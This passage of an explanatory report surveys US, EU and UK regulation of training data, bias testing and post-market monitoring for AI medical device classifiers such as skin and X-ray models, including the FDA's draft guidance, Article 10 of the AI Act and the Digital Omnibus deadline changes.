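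This guidance, which the FDA issued in January 2025, is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on a lower-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has moved it to the top list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, because FDA guidance consists of recommendations. The law does require makers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring the performance of devices that use the 510(k) process.

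In January 2026, the FDA loosened its policy on software that supports doctors' decisions. It dropped automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, from the factors that help determine whether such software counts as a medical device (Mondaq, *"Deregulation" On The Menu*, 2026). The change doesn't exempt skin or X-ray classifiers, because software that analyses medical images isn't eligible for this exclusion from the device category.

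The European Union has binding rules on the data behind high-risk AI systems, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Makers must also look for biases likely to affect health and safety and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must take account of the setting where the system will be used, which could plausibly include whether a clinic's staff mark patients' skin before photographing it.

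Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because European device law already requires an outside body to assess them. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that industry groups asked for an exemption in 2026 and didn't get one. However, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date in the published text.

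The duties may also shrink before then. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the European Commission limit a requirement of the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed a revision of device law that would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

The Omnibus should also help hospitals check a classifier themselves. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The AI Act already let makers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extends this to organisations that use the systems. A hospital could therefore compare a skin classifier's errors between ethnic groups if it could show that this was strictly necessary.

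The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 10 for medical devices. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require devices to be safe and to perform as intended, but contain no specific rules on training data. In 2021 the British regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles of good machine learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada. These non-binding principles recommend datasets that represent the intended patients and test data that is independent of the training data. In England, the National Health Service's clinical safety standards have long required makers of health software, and the organisations that install it, to write a safety case and keep a log of hazards, where a known reliance on ink would belong.

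Under these American, European and British rules, makers are expected to examine their data, test on suitable patients and control the risks they find. None of the rules requires makers to prove that a classifier does not use a biased feature. Current methods can't prove this, but a regulator could require tests for a published list of known artefacts, with enough diseased patients in each group for meaningful results.
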